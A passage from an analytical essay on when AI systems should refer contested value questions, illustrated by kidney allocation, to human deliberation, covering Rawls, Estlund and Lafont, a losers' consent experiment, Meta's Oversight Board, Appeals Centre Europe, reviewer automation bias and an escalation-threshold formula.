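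The opening premise draws most on Rawls. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* quotes his "liberal principle of legitimacy", under which political power is fully proper only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Given reasonable pluralism, no single religious or moral doctrine could justify coercion to all citizens. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he proposes that citizens debating fundamental political questions give one another reasons addressed to them as citizens. By that standard, an official could defend a waiting list by citing survival or medical need, but not by claiming that God prefers the young.

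Rawls's principle gives the argument limited support because it concerns the essentials of a constitution, which don't include a rule for allocating kidneys. A lawfully established public body can set the rules for a waiting list without convening an assembly, as OPTN did. Legislatures, courts and agencies that hold public hearings may all have acceptable procedures. The argument gives stronger grounds for ruling out the AI developer as judge than for choosing which people should decide.

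Why should the procedure involve deliberation? Estlund considers deciding political questions by flipping a coin. A coin flip is fair in that nobody has more influence over it than anyone else, and it takes almost no effort. But hardly anyone would accept laws made that way, so people must want more than fairness from a procedure. They also want it to use what people know.

His model is the criminal jury. If a jury convicts someone after a proper trial, the jailer has a duty to keep him locked up, and if it acquits him, nobody may punish him privately. Within limits, these duties hold even when the verdict is wrong. They would be hard to explain if jurors decided the verdict by drawing lots, because its moral force depends partly on a process of evidence, cross-examination and discussion that tends to find the truth.

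Estlund calls this structure *epistemic proceduralism* ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge). A decision binds people because of the procedure that produced it. That procedure must do better than chance and must be the best at finding right answers among the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view, but it needn't be the most accurate one possible. An assembly that heard evidence about survival and waiting times could plausibly meet this standard, but this would be hard to prove, because nobody has an independently correct answer about age to compare with its conclusions.

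The economist Bryan Caplan isn't persuaded. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), part of an online debate with Estlund in Cato Unbound, he says that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason to obey someone than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already conceded, in *On Bosses* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would, and that some bosses can be legitimate. But he argues that knowing best gives someone authority only if the claim to know best is itself generally acceptable. Caplan thinks this comes close to a circular defence of democracy.

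The charge is fairly strong against Rawls, who counts a doctrine as reasonable only if it accepts constitutional democracy. That definition excludes people who would rather have experts in charge before the argument begins. The charge is weaker against Estlund, since nobody has to assume democracy to dismiss a belief in racial rule. In any case, Caplan's objection does little to help an AI developer, because many sensible people doubt that a company's model would make the best decisions about who should get a kidney, and their doubt is neither crazy nor vicious.

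### Forecasts of what people would decide

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, defend the premise about prediction. They argue that an AI should not choose the questions scientists study, even if it understood human values perfectly, and they compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

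On Estlund's theory, a jury's verdict binds people partly because juries tend to be right. A perfect forecast of the verdict would be right just as often, but it might predict every change of mind without anyone having answered the losing side. In a deliberation, people have to answer one another's objections, and anyone who doubts the result can ask what was said. Nobody could confirm that a forecast was perfect, either, without holding at least some of the deliberations it was supposed to replace.

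The statistical jury that Sorensen and colleagues describe is a forecast of this kind, though it predicts ratings rather than a discussion. Such a forecast could still be useful. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that aggregates preferences and makes proposals, provided that people set the standards, can reject the proposals, and adopt them only for reasons they can state. They accept that full deliberation takes a lot of resources and that communities reserve it for important decisions. The transplant programme might use forecasts to identify which of fifty minor rules are likely to divide people, then bring people together to discuss those.

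### People left out of the assembly

Many supporters of referral would like citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that this would make a political system less legitimate. In her view, the people bound by a decision must be able to endorse it, and most of them were never in the room. She presents defenders of binding assemblies with a dilemma:

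- *They can appeal to the quality of the assembly's decisions.* But then it is unclear why its members should be a random sample of citizens. Experts might decide better, and so might a panel that included foreigners or left out biased citizens. The same reasoning would also count against letting an uninformed public vote in elections.
- *They can appeal to its resemblance to the public.* But deliberation changes people. As Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Democracy without Shortcuts* asks in a discussion of Lafont's work, can everyone else still regard the participants as being like them?

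In Meta's 2023 forum, for example, many US participants stopped wanting a chatbot to identify itself in every response. Americans who didn't take part didn't hear the arguments that changed those participants' minds, so they had no new reason to change their own.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to *blind deference*, which means accepting someone's decisions with no reason to expect that they match what you would decide yourself, given the relevant information and time to think. Delegation needn't be blind. A voter who picks a representative because they share the same aims has some reason to expect a match, unlike one who picks by tossing a coin.

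Lafont answers two critics, including Jane Mansbridge. On Lafont's reading, Mansbridge thinks citizens aren't deferring blindly if they authorise a body and can later withdraw its power. Lafont replies that people could authorise a dictator on the same terms. The comparison seems exaggerated for a panel that decides one question and then disbands. But her underlying point still holds, because a 68-year-old who agrees to let a random panel decide has no particular reason to think it will share her view of age.

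Robert Goodin describes a citizen who accepts majority rule because, under certain conditions, it lets her get her way more often than any other rule would. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly. Goodin's argument works better for someone who votes on many laws over a lifetime, winning some and losing others, than for a patient who needs a kidney, because winning other votes wouldn't make up for losing that one.

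Lafont would keep assemblies but change what they are for. They can show members of the wider public what people like them concluded and why, and leave the decision to institutions that the public can hold to account. The transplant programme could publish its assembly's recommendation along with the minority's objections, and the body with legal responsibility could then decide and defend its choice.

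Her objection doesn't favour the alternatives to an assembly, though. She grants that assembly members represent the public better than judges, experts or bureaucrats do. A hospital ethics committee that made binding rules would therefore face the same objection, with less claim to resemble the people bound by them, and an AI developer would have even less claim than the committee.

### Panels that a company controls

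Referral can also fail because the organiser keeps the real power. When AI companies have held public exercises, they have decided which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Lazar and Manuali mention that some people might dismiss projects funded by large technology companies as "democracy-washing". They set motives aside and judge the projects on their merits, which is fair, but motives matter when a company claims a public mandate.

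A panel that a company is free to ignore can't authorise what the company does. Its report is at most evidence of what some informed people think. The company could strengthen the panel by letting an independent body choose the members and by promising in advance to follow the recommendations, or at least to explain publicly whenever it doesn't.

Even a binding promise covers only the questions the company sends. The company might let a panel decide how often a chatbot should say it is a bot, but keep for itself the decision about whether to make chatbots humanlike at all. A panel with the right to add questions to its own agenda would be harder to steer, and companies will probably be less willing to set one up.

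### A product used in many countries

A transplant network's rule applies to a known group of people, but a chatbot with users in nearly every country has no single public to consult. A random sample of 500 people from the world's roughly eight billion would include about one person for every 16 million, so a country of five million would usually have no participants. Giving each country the same number of participants would also make the sample unrepresentative, because one citizen of a small country would count as much as hundreds of Indians.

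Political theorists disagree about who should have a say when a decision crosses borders. Some favor the "all affected" principle, which includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, and others favor the "all subjected" principle, which includes everyone who has to obey it. Lafont argues that democracy can extend beyond the nation state without giving up the "all subjected" principle. Her position helps here because most single decisions have an identifiable group of people subject to them, such as the patients in a transplant network or the pupils and parents of a school. An AI can refer the decision to a body that is accountable to that group, even if the company that built the AI is on another continent.

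The problem remains for rules about the model's own behaviour, which apply to everyone who uses it. A company can vary some rules by country, but it can't give every culture a separate model, and local majorities may want rules that harm local minorities. On contested questions that don't need a common rule, laying out the range of views avoids much of this problem because users in Norway and Nigeria can draw different conclusions from the same reply, though they still rely on one company's view of which answers are reasonable.

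### Private questions

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to have a genetic test for an incurable disease that killed her father. Reasonable people disagree about such tests, so a system that referred every contested question to a panel would refer hers. This would expose something private, and even if the system deleted her name, it would still be treating her choice as other people's business.

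Supporters of referral might reply that she could find other people's judgment helpful. That may be true, and it is a good reason to offer her a referral, but a poor reason to make one without asking. Estlund's point about doctors applies here, since a panel has no more right than a surgeon to make a decision about her body without her consent. A panel could also advise in advance on what chatbots should tell people considering genetic tests. It would then never see her conversation, and its advice would govern what the model tells her, but she would still decide what to do.

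Her sister may share the disease gene and have a stake in the result. That could be a reason for the model to mention the sister, but it is hardly a reason to let a panel of strangers decide about the blood test.

### Accepting a decision after losing

These arguments concern what people *ought* to accept, but political scientists also study what people do accept. They call it *losers' consent* when people who didn't get the outcome they wanted still regard the decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system that let people hear one another's experiences would strengthen losers' consent.

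The participants were 181 people in the United States with at least a year's work experience. Each voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for hiring domestic applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, they saw a simulated decision that always went against their vote.

The experiment varied whether participants had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, and whether they saw an interactive chart before the decision. The chart positioned interviewees by how much a model predicted they would support the proposal, and let participants listen to clips of them describing their experiences. The software directed each viewer to three interviewees, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. Forty-two participants had both the interview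 and the chart, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the chart, and 47 had neither.

The table gives the effect of the chart on people who hadn't taken the interview, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of the chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.06 |
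| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Change in support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The increases in trust and understanding are large, but the evidence is weaker for compliance, which is arguably closest to what losers' consent means. The chart didn't measurably change people's opinions on the policies, which suggests that it helped them accept losing even though they still disagreed.

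The chart raised trust much less among people who had taken the interview. Adding the paper's estimate for the combination (-0.53) to the chart's effect on trust leaves a gain of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse when they lost. The interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. If a referral asks people for their views at length and the decision then goes against them, it may lose some of the trust that openness would otherwise bring.

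The comparison somewhat overstates the chart's benefit. People who didn't see it learned almost nothing about how others had voted or why, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the condition with neither feature may have been artificially weak. The decisions were also simulated, so no one's wages depended on them. The chart relied on predictions that matched people's stated positions 82 per cent of the time on average. In a close vote, errors mostly in one direction could reverse the result.

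A more serious problem with using the results to judge legitimacy is that the researchers fixed every outcome in advance. They chose which interviewees to show so that average support on the chart would match the result. This sensibly ensured that everyone lost, but people came to trust a process that hadn't counted their votes. A company could gain trust in the same way with a carefully selected display. Trust is therefore poor evidence that a procedure is legitimate, and outsiders need to be able to check how it produced its result.

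The chart was a kind of range of answers that linked views to real people, and it accompanied a decision instead of replacing one. This suggests that a range of views could also be useful after a question is referred for human deliberation. The transplant programme could publish its ruling with recorded accounts from patients and donors' families on each side. These accounts would give patients who lose out under the ruling a better explanation than majority support, which one participant in the study dismissed by saying "That's not a reason".

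### Value judgments that look technical

An AI system can also settle a contested question without anyone noticing. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is concerned with US federal agencies, which have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. He sorts their decisions into three types and argues that AI suits them to different degrees. The waiting-list examples here are additions to his scheme:

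| Type of decision | Waiting-list example | Suitable role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| High volume, little discretion | Checking whether a patient meets the published criteria | Process applications, flag unusual cases and explain results |
| Technical rule-making | Forecasting how a new rule would affect survival | Summarise evidence and make expert judgment easier to check |
| Value-laden trade-off | Deciding how many years of life would justify less access for older patients | Show what the choice is, and who would gain and lose |

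Caputo argues that value-laden trade-offs need democratic legitimation, which no technical system, however capable, can supply. Courts can't fully supply it either. They can check whether an agency kept a record and gave reasons, but the agency may still lack authority from Congress to choose between the values at stake. An AI that claims to resolve such a trade-off without human participation risks what he calls "values laundering", in which a moral choice appears to be the neutral output of an algorithm.

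The US kidney formula shows how easily this could happen. The weight it gives a candidate's age in predicting survival is a technical matter that better data could correct. Giving the best fifth of kidneys to the fifth of candidates with the longest predicted survival is a moral choice, and no data could show that a tenth or a third would be wrong. OPTN made that choice in public, after years of argument. A model asked to "optimise the allocation" could return the formula and the cut-off together, and an administrator might see both as just numbers.

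One way to catch this is to ask whether two people who accepted all the same forecasts could still disagree about the recommendation. If they could, the recommendation contains a value judgment, which someone with authority should make. Human experts can fail this test too. Caputo notes that scholars have accused scientific advisers of the same kind of laundering, so replacing the model with a committee of specialists isn't enough.

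The role Caputo gives AI in these cases is close to laying out a range of answers, and it has the same weakness, since a system that identifies winners and losers has to choose which losses to mention. He accepts that an AI's framing could manipulate a deliberation when it should inform it, and he says designers must guard against this, but he is less clear about how they could tell that they had succeeded.

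### Language models inside democratic procedures

AI can still be used when a question is referred to human deliberation. Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects, mostly from the year or so after GPT-4's release in 2023, that used language models in four ways: to summarise what people said, combine their opinions into a group position, stand in for individual voters, and facilitate discussion. They judged these uses against values that democracy serves, such as equal standing, control over those in power, participation, and giving losers a reason to accept defeat.

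Lazar and Manuali's strongest doubts concern models that produce the group's position. After an ordinary vote, the losing side can recount the ballots. If a language model writes a consensus statement, the losers can't reproduce its reasoning or rule out that the model was biased or that someone steered it with hidden instructions. They conclude that a procedure for settling conflicts of interest must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models can't currently meet those conditions and may never.

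This objection still partly applies to the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues discuss. Members can inspect its voting rule and how it was applied, but the rankings it counts are a model's predictions, which they have no way to check. Letting members submit their own rankings before the result becomes final would remove much of the problem.

Models that stand in for voters raise a different worry, because they extrapolate from what a person thinks now, while democratic discussion gives people a chance to change their minds by dealing with opponents directly. Delegating also removes the person's own participation, which Lazar and Manuali consider valuable in itself. They worry less about models that facilitate discussion, though they suspect that people compromise more readily face to face than online, and they acknowledge that others disagree.

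The complaint about inaccurate summaries may become outdated, since it rests on research from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Better performance wouldn't answer the complaint about participation, and it would answer the one about opacity only if people outside the company could verify how the model reached its result.

An ethics committee's private discussion isn't transparent either. The patient who loses can't replay it, and the members may not know their own motives. But the patient can ask them to explain themselves, appeal to another body, and campaign for their removal. A model can also generate an explanation on request, but for it to carry similar weight, some person or institution would have to take responsibility for it and have the power to change the decision if the explanation turned out to be wrong.

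## The time and money that referral takes

People who take responsibility for a decision need time to reach it, and someone has to pay for that time. A model can list the main views on donor kidneys in seconds and at almost no cost. A referral can take from about a day to several months. It can require as little as a few hours of doctors' time or cost up to nearly two million euros.

### Juries and assemblies

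The OECD's database of citizens' juries, assemblies and similar processes had 733 entries by 2023. An earlier edition covered 289 processes held between 1986 and October 2019. Participants met for an average of 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks, according to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė.

The meetings account for only part of the delay, because organisers first have to define the question, recruit a random sample, choose experts and prepare the briefing. In the cases where the OECD had data on this preparation, almost all organisers needed at least five weeks and about half needed 12 weeks or more. A citizens' jury, the most common type, then met over about five weeks. If the transplant programme started planning a jury at the beginning of January, it could expect recommendations in mid-March at the earliest, and quite possibly in May.

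The programme would then have to decide what to do with the recommendations, since most of these processes only gave advice. Of the 55 cases where the OECD had data on what happened next, authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent and none in 11 per cent. This is encouraging, though authorities that ignored a jury may have been less likely to publish what they did, which would make the results look better than they were. Changing a contested rule can also take far longer than a jury's discussion of it, as it did with US kidney allocation, which took eleven years of work.

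Costs vary more than durations do. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* gives average costs of €13,000 for a citizens' council (a small, short process), about €66,600 for a citizens' jury, and about €1.8 million for a citizens' assembly. A typical jury had 34 members and met for about four days, so it cost roughly €2,000 per member, or just under €500 per member per day.

These figures come from only 72 processes and were converted to euros at the exchange rates of May 2020. Prices have risen since. The database contained only six citizens' assemblies, so one expensive assembly could have raised that average a lot. The database had no cost data for deliberative polls, the kind of event that Meta held in 2023.

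Česnulaitytė says the cost depends on the type of process, its length, the number of participants and the organisers' experience. Local events are cheaper because people travel less and don't need hotels. A permanent body probably also pays less for each panel than an authority that starts from nothing, because it already has staff and procedures.

Some questions don't suit an assembly, however much time and money is available. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a list of such questions from the Kettering Foundation, an American organisation that studies democracy. The list includes issues that need an immediate response, which rules out asking a jury who should get a kidney that is available tonight. It also includes issues that need only a yes or a no. This exclusion is more awkward, because many single decisions are of that kind, such as whether a post stays up. The transplant programme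 can often avoid the problem by asking for a rule, since "How should we balance years gained against years waited?" gives a jury more to discuss than "Should age count?"

### A permanent board

The Oversight Board already has 21 members from around the world, a staff and a written procedure, so it doesn't have to recruit anyone when a new question arrives. It reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Many of its cases depend on contested questions, such as how much violent language to tolerate in political protest.

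Users can appeal to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases to it. A committee then picks the cases to hear. The Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) give "importance and precedential impact" as examples of the criteria. A panel of members discusses each case and drafts a decision, which the rest of the Board reviews before release.

The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024) sets a target of 90 days for a standard case. Meta then has a week to act on the post, according to Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021). People read most posts within days of publication, so an author who wins after three months gets the post back too late to reach its audience.

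Very few people who appeal to the Oversight Board get a ruling. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-two of the decisions were standard, two were expedited, and 31 were summary decisions, which deal with cases where Meta has already admitted its mistake. The Board therefore resolved a live disagreement with the company only about 34 times.

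The Board is also expensive, though public figures for its funding differ. According to BloombergQuint's *Facebook's Content Oversight Board May Take Months for Decisions*, the company set aside $130 million to help fund the Board's first six years, or about $22 million a year. The Board's annual report says the company contributed a further $30 million in 2024, meant to cover its work through 2027. A May 2026 CNA news report, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, instead describes the 2024 commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years.

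At $22 million a year, 65 decisions would cost about $330,000 each, several times the average price of a citizens' jury. This overstates the cost of a ruling, because the money also paid for 48 recommendations, a long policy opinion and two white papers. The calculation also divides an early budget by a later year's output, and the Board has made cuts since. But even a tenth of that cost would be too much for routine disputes.

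Meta funds the Board that reviews its decisions. It can't take back money it has already put into the Board's trust, but it can decline to add more. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* cites reporting that Meta had considered abandoning the project before agreeing to the latest $13 million. A transplant programme that relied on a permanent board would need to know who would fund the board in five years.

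One critic, quoted in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025), said that effective oversight "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster". This is hard to dispute for individual appeals, because the Board would have had to issue about 86 times as many decisions to rule on one per cent of the appeals it received in 2024. Its best defence is that it doesn't need to, because a well-chosen ruling can govern cases the Board never sees.

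### How one ruling governs many cases

The Board's opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", is an example. Meta keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous. It used to remove posts that applied the word to anyone on the list, because it presumed the word was praise. Meta told the Board that the word led to more removals under its content rules than any other.

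Whether to allow the word "shaheed" is contested. A permissive rule will leave up some posts that celebrate killers, while a strict one will remove news reports, mourning and ordinary political argument. Reviewing the removed posts one by one would have taken the Board centuries, so in 2024 it issued a single *policy advisory opinion*, a type of ruling that addresses a general rule. It found that the word has several meanings and isn't always praise, and it advised Meta to allow it unless a post also contained signs of violence or praised someone on the list.

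Meta adopted most of this advice. The Board's staff then compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, and found that the daily number of posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times had risen by 19.5 per cent. The comparison has no control group, and the news could have led people to use the word more often. The rise also doesn't show that the new rule is better, because someone who favoured the old rule would expect the same rise and regret it. But it does suggest that one opinion affected many posts whose authors never appealed.

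Other recommendations have had a similar reach. The Board advised Meta to consider gentler penalties. Since early 2025, most people who break a less serious rule for the first time can avoid a mark against their account by completing a short lesson. Nearly three million people started the lesson in three months.

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* explains that the Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its recommendations about general rules are not. Meta must reply publicly to a recommendation within 60 days, but can reject it. The Board's binding power therefore covers a handful of posts a year, plus identical posts in a similar context, which Facebook promised in 2021 to treat the same way. The "shaheed" opinion had a far wider effect, but only because Meta agreed with it.

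How often Meta agrees depends on what counts as agreement. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of recommendations. But in the annual report's own breakdown of 317 recommendations, published evidence shows that Meta had fully carried out 60 and partly carried out 47, about a third in total. Another 89 were in progress. For 47 more, Meta said that it had done the work or was already doing it, but published nothing to prove it. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes for Meta that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response doesn't necessarily mean that Meta changed anything.

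When one ruling decides many cases, a mistake in it affects all of them. Meta stores images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and software removes every new copy. In 2022 the Oversight Board found that a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, so the software kept removing it whoever posted it. A bad rule for ranking kidney patients would likewise affect every patient ranked under it. Anyone who refers a general question therefore needs a way to reopen it when individual cases look wrong, and the people who lose under a rule are often the first to notice a problem.

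### Deciding disputes one at a time

A different kind of body takes individual complaints in large numbers. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people who disagree with a platform's decision can take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts. Appeals Centre Europe (2025), one of these bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025 and made over 1,500 decisions. Its next report, for April 2025 to March 2026, shows much faster growth. This table sets that year beside the Oversight Board's 2024:

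| | Oversight Board | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals or disputes received | 558,235 | More than 24,000 |
| Decisions | 65 | 10,285 |
| Time | 90-day target for standard cases | 65 days on average |
| Main question | Does the decision respect Meta's rules and human rights, and should the rules change? | Did the platform follow its own rules? |
| Effect | Binding on the post, advisory on the rules | Advisory |

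Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,000 decisions in a year, but in 7,378 of them, or 72 per cent, it never saw the content. The total therefore does not show that human review can keep up with demand. If a platform fails to send the disputed material within 30 days, the Centre can find for the user by default, which gives the user a nominal win without anyone having considered the merits of the case. Platforms supplied content least often when users challenged the suspension of an account, doing so in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

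That leaves about 2,900 decisions in which someone reviewed the content, still roughly 45 times as many as the Board made. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of them. People choose which decisions to dispute, presumably the ones that look worst, so this figure is not the platforms' error rate.

The Centre can work at this volume partly because its staff have the easier task of deciding whether a platform correctly applied its existing policies, with reference to human rights. Hate speech cases still require judgment, but a reviewer with a written definition can settle one faster than a board that has to ask whether the definition is right. The Centre doesn't comment on general policy in its decisions, so the next person with the same complaint has to start again.

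The Centre's decisions don't bind the platforms either, and users waited an average of 65 days for them. Three civil society groups won most of their more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up, but the Centre knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had then acted.

The waiting time may also be growing. In its first report, the Centre said the average had fallen to a few weeks. The later average was 65 days, which is below the 90 days the law allows for a normal case. Higher demand could explain the difference, since the monthly number of eligible disputes rose ninefold during the year the later average covers. The large number of default decisions could also explain it, because each may include a 30-day wait for content that never arrives.

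A transplant programme would need both kinds of body. One like the Board could decide how much age should count, and one like the Centre could hear a patient who says the hospital recorded her waiting time wrongly. If the programme had only a body like the Centre, it would correct many mistakes in applying a rule that nobody had properly examined.

### Expert review in a hurry

Experts can decide faster when a case is urgent. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*, the Board can decide an urgent case in as little as 48 hours, though it may take up to 30 days. It saves time by having a panel decide instead of the whole membership and by not inviting public comments. The Board used this procedure for two decisions in 2024, both about violence after Venezuela's election.

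Experts who already know the country may not need public comments to tell a threat from a slogan. Losing the comments matters more when the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, because they are the part of the process in which the people who will bear that risk get to speak.

Hospital ethics services make a similar trade-off between speed and the number of people consulted. A full committee may meet only once a month, so many hospitals let one or two trained members talk to the family and staff on the ward and give advice, often within a day or so of an urgent request. That is quick enough for the son who has to decide about his unconscious mother's treatment, because doctors can usually continue the treatment in the meantime. But he gets the judgment of two people when a committee might have offered ten, and the two may not include a member who would have objected.

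Even this is too slow for some decisions. Surgeons generally want to transplant a donated kidney within about a day, and matching and transport take up much of that time. The programme has to decide beforehand how to weigh age against waiting time, because there is no time to deliberate once a kidney has been donated.

### When reviewers stop reviewing

Speed and volume together create another problem. Suppose that a company has an AI agent moderate its platform and hand its least certain decisions to human reviewers. The number of reviewers it needs is

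$$R = \frac{N \times q \times t}{T}$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions the agent makes in a day, $q$ is the share it refers, $t$ is the time a careful review takes and $T$ is the length of a reviewer's working day. With 100,000 decisions, a referral rate of 5 per cent, five minutes for each review and an eight-hour day, the company needs about 52 reviewers with no breaks.

Now suppose it has ten reviewers. If they spend five minutes on each case, they can carefully review 960 of the 5,000 that arrive each day. The backlog then grows by about 4,000 cases a day, and some people wait for months. If they clear the queue instead, they have less than a minute for each case. Most managers can see a backlog more easily than a careless review, so rushed reviews are the more likely outcome.

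A reviewer with less than a minute per case is likely to use the AI's recommendation as a shortcut. If the agent is right in 90 per cent of the cases it refers, a reviewer who always agrees will also be right 90 per cent of the time and will finish work on time. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means reading the post, finding the rule and perhaps writing a reason. If the whole team always agrees, it will approve 500 wrong decisions a day. The reviewers may not notice that their habits have changed, because the other 4,500 cases cause them no trouble.

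*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Hospitals have a related problem called alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about so many possible drug interactions that they get used to dismissing the warnings, including the occasional one that matters.

Three Meta moderators reviewed a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay, and left it up even though it showed the men's faces and broke four of Meta's rules, according to Meta's Oversight Board. The Board doesn't say whether the moderators were rushed, so the case isn't direct evidence of overload, but it shows that adding human reviews doesn't guarantee that anyone catches the mistake.

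The backlog appeared in a programme called cross-check, under which posts by prominent users got extra human review before removal. Some harmful posts stayed up for weeks or months while they waited. After the Board objected, Meta cut the handling time by 96 per cent for nine-tenths of the cases in the queue. That is a large improvement for anyone the posts were hurting, though it would be more reassuring to know how often the faster reviews were right.

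A company can encourage reviewers to check cases carefully in a few ways. It can lower its *escalation threshold*, the level of confidence below which the agent hands a decision to a person, so that reviewers get fewer cases and give each one more attention. It can hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a view. It can also add cases with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve nearly everything and miss most of the planted mistakes, the company is paying for reviews that catch few errors.

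Another option is to refer a recurring question only once. If a thousand of the 5,000 daily cases depend on whether a certain insult is hate speech, a thousand hurried reviewers' guesses will be inconsistent as well as poor. It would be better to put the question to people with time to think about it and let the agent apply their answer. When a company can't review a case in time, it should say so. The default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe frustrate users, but the Centre at least publishes how many there are and doesn't call them reviews.

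### Cheaper deliberation

Several projects use AI to reduce the time and money that deliberation takes. The best-known is the Habermas Machine. In tests with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups tended to be less divided after using it.

The system saves the cost of a mediator, lets many groups work at once, and avoids travel and hotel bills because people can take part from home. But it also removes most of the contact between participants, since each person deals with the model and never has to answer someone who disagrees face to face. Someone who thinks that age shouldn't count would learn from a good statement that others think it should, and might learn why, but he wouldn't hear it from a 25-year-old on dialysis or be able to ask her questions.

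Using the Habermas Machine would also shorten only the meetings, and preparation takes about 12 of the 17 weeks that a jury may need. Even if the machine cut the meetings from five weeks to a single evening, the programme would still wait about 12 weeks for a fair question, a random sample and a briefing that both sides accept.

Other projects keep the assembly and use AI for supporting jobs. Software ran the small groups in Meta's 2023 forum, which had 1,545 participants. Without it, the forum would have needed about 155 human facilitators if each group had ten people and all the groups met at the same time. Language models can also translate between participants, take notes, and draft briefing papers, which could shorten the preparation. People still talk to one another and decide, so this approach gives up much less than the Habermas Machine does.

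It does remove some human judgment from the discussion. A good facilitator notices when someone has gone quiet because she is upset rather than because she agrees, but software that counts speaking turns may prompt her at the worst moment. Summaries are a bigger worry, given the biases that Lazar and Manuali warn about. A simple safeguard is to let each group correct the summary of its discussion before anyone else reads it. Briefings need a similar check. A model might draft one in an hour, but the critics of the transplant programme would still need a couple of weeks to find what it had left out.

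The largest saving would come from replacing the participants. Some proposals use AI agents, each built from a person's survey answers or from a long interview, to debate or vote in place of members of the public. Once the agents exist, asking another question costs almost nothing. An organisation could put a thousand questions to them overnight, which neither a jury nor the Oversight Board could handle.

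It is tempting to think that more agents make the result more accurate. The expected squared error in an estimate of public support is

$$\text{error}^2 = b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the level of support among the people or agents in the sample, $n$ is how many there are, and $b$ is the bias, the amount by which they differ on average from the public. Adding participants shrinks only the last term. With 400 people and support near 50 per cent, that term contributes an error of about 2.5 percentage points. With a million agents it contributes about 0.05 points. But if the model behind the agents overstates support for putting the young first by 6 points, a million agents will overstate it by 6 points too, and the result will look extremely precise.

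Human samples are also biased, because people who volunteer for a weekend of discussion aren't typical. But their members can still raise points the organisers didn't expect. A juror might mention that patients in her village miss their dialysis because the bus stops running at six, and the jury might then decide that waiting time is an unfair measure. An agent can raise such a point only if it appears in the interview or in the model's training data. Agents also go out of date. If a man was healthy when he was interviewed in 2024 and has since developed kidney disease, his agent will still give the views he held before he was ill.

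Simulation leaves the original interview as the only human participation, and the person interviewed may lose control even of that, since he agreed to answer questions about himself, not to have opinions attributed to him on each new question. Simulation would be easier to defend as a rehearsal for a real jury. The programme could test its draft briefing on the agents, see which passages they misread or which arguments they never encountered, and fix those before the jury arrived. To rely on simulated answers for anything more, it should spend some of the savings on real juries for a random sample of the same questions, and publish how often the simulated and real answers disagreed.

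## Choosing between a range of answers and referral

An organisation that can afford only a few juries has to choose which questions to send them. Engineers have a formula for a similar choice, whether an AI system should act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a human reviewer. The formula works when everyone can recognise a wrong decision. People who disagree about a contested question also disagree about which decisions are wrong, so the formula alone isn't enough to choose between giving a range of answers and referring the question.

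### The escalation threshold

Suppose an AI agent removes spam from a platform. Let $p$ be the probability that its decision about a post is right, $c_\ell$ the cost of a human review, and $c_w$ the cost of a wrong decision. A right decision costs nothing. If the agent acts, its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_w$. If it escalates, the cost is $c_\ell$. It should therefore escalate when

$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

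If an error costs four times as much as a review, an agent should act without review only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. With a €1 review and a €4 error, an agent that is 80 per cent sure expects to lose 80 cents by acting, which is less than the price of the review. At 70 per cent it expects to lose €1.20, so the review is worth paying for.

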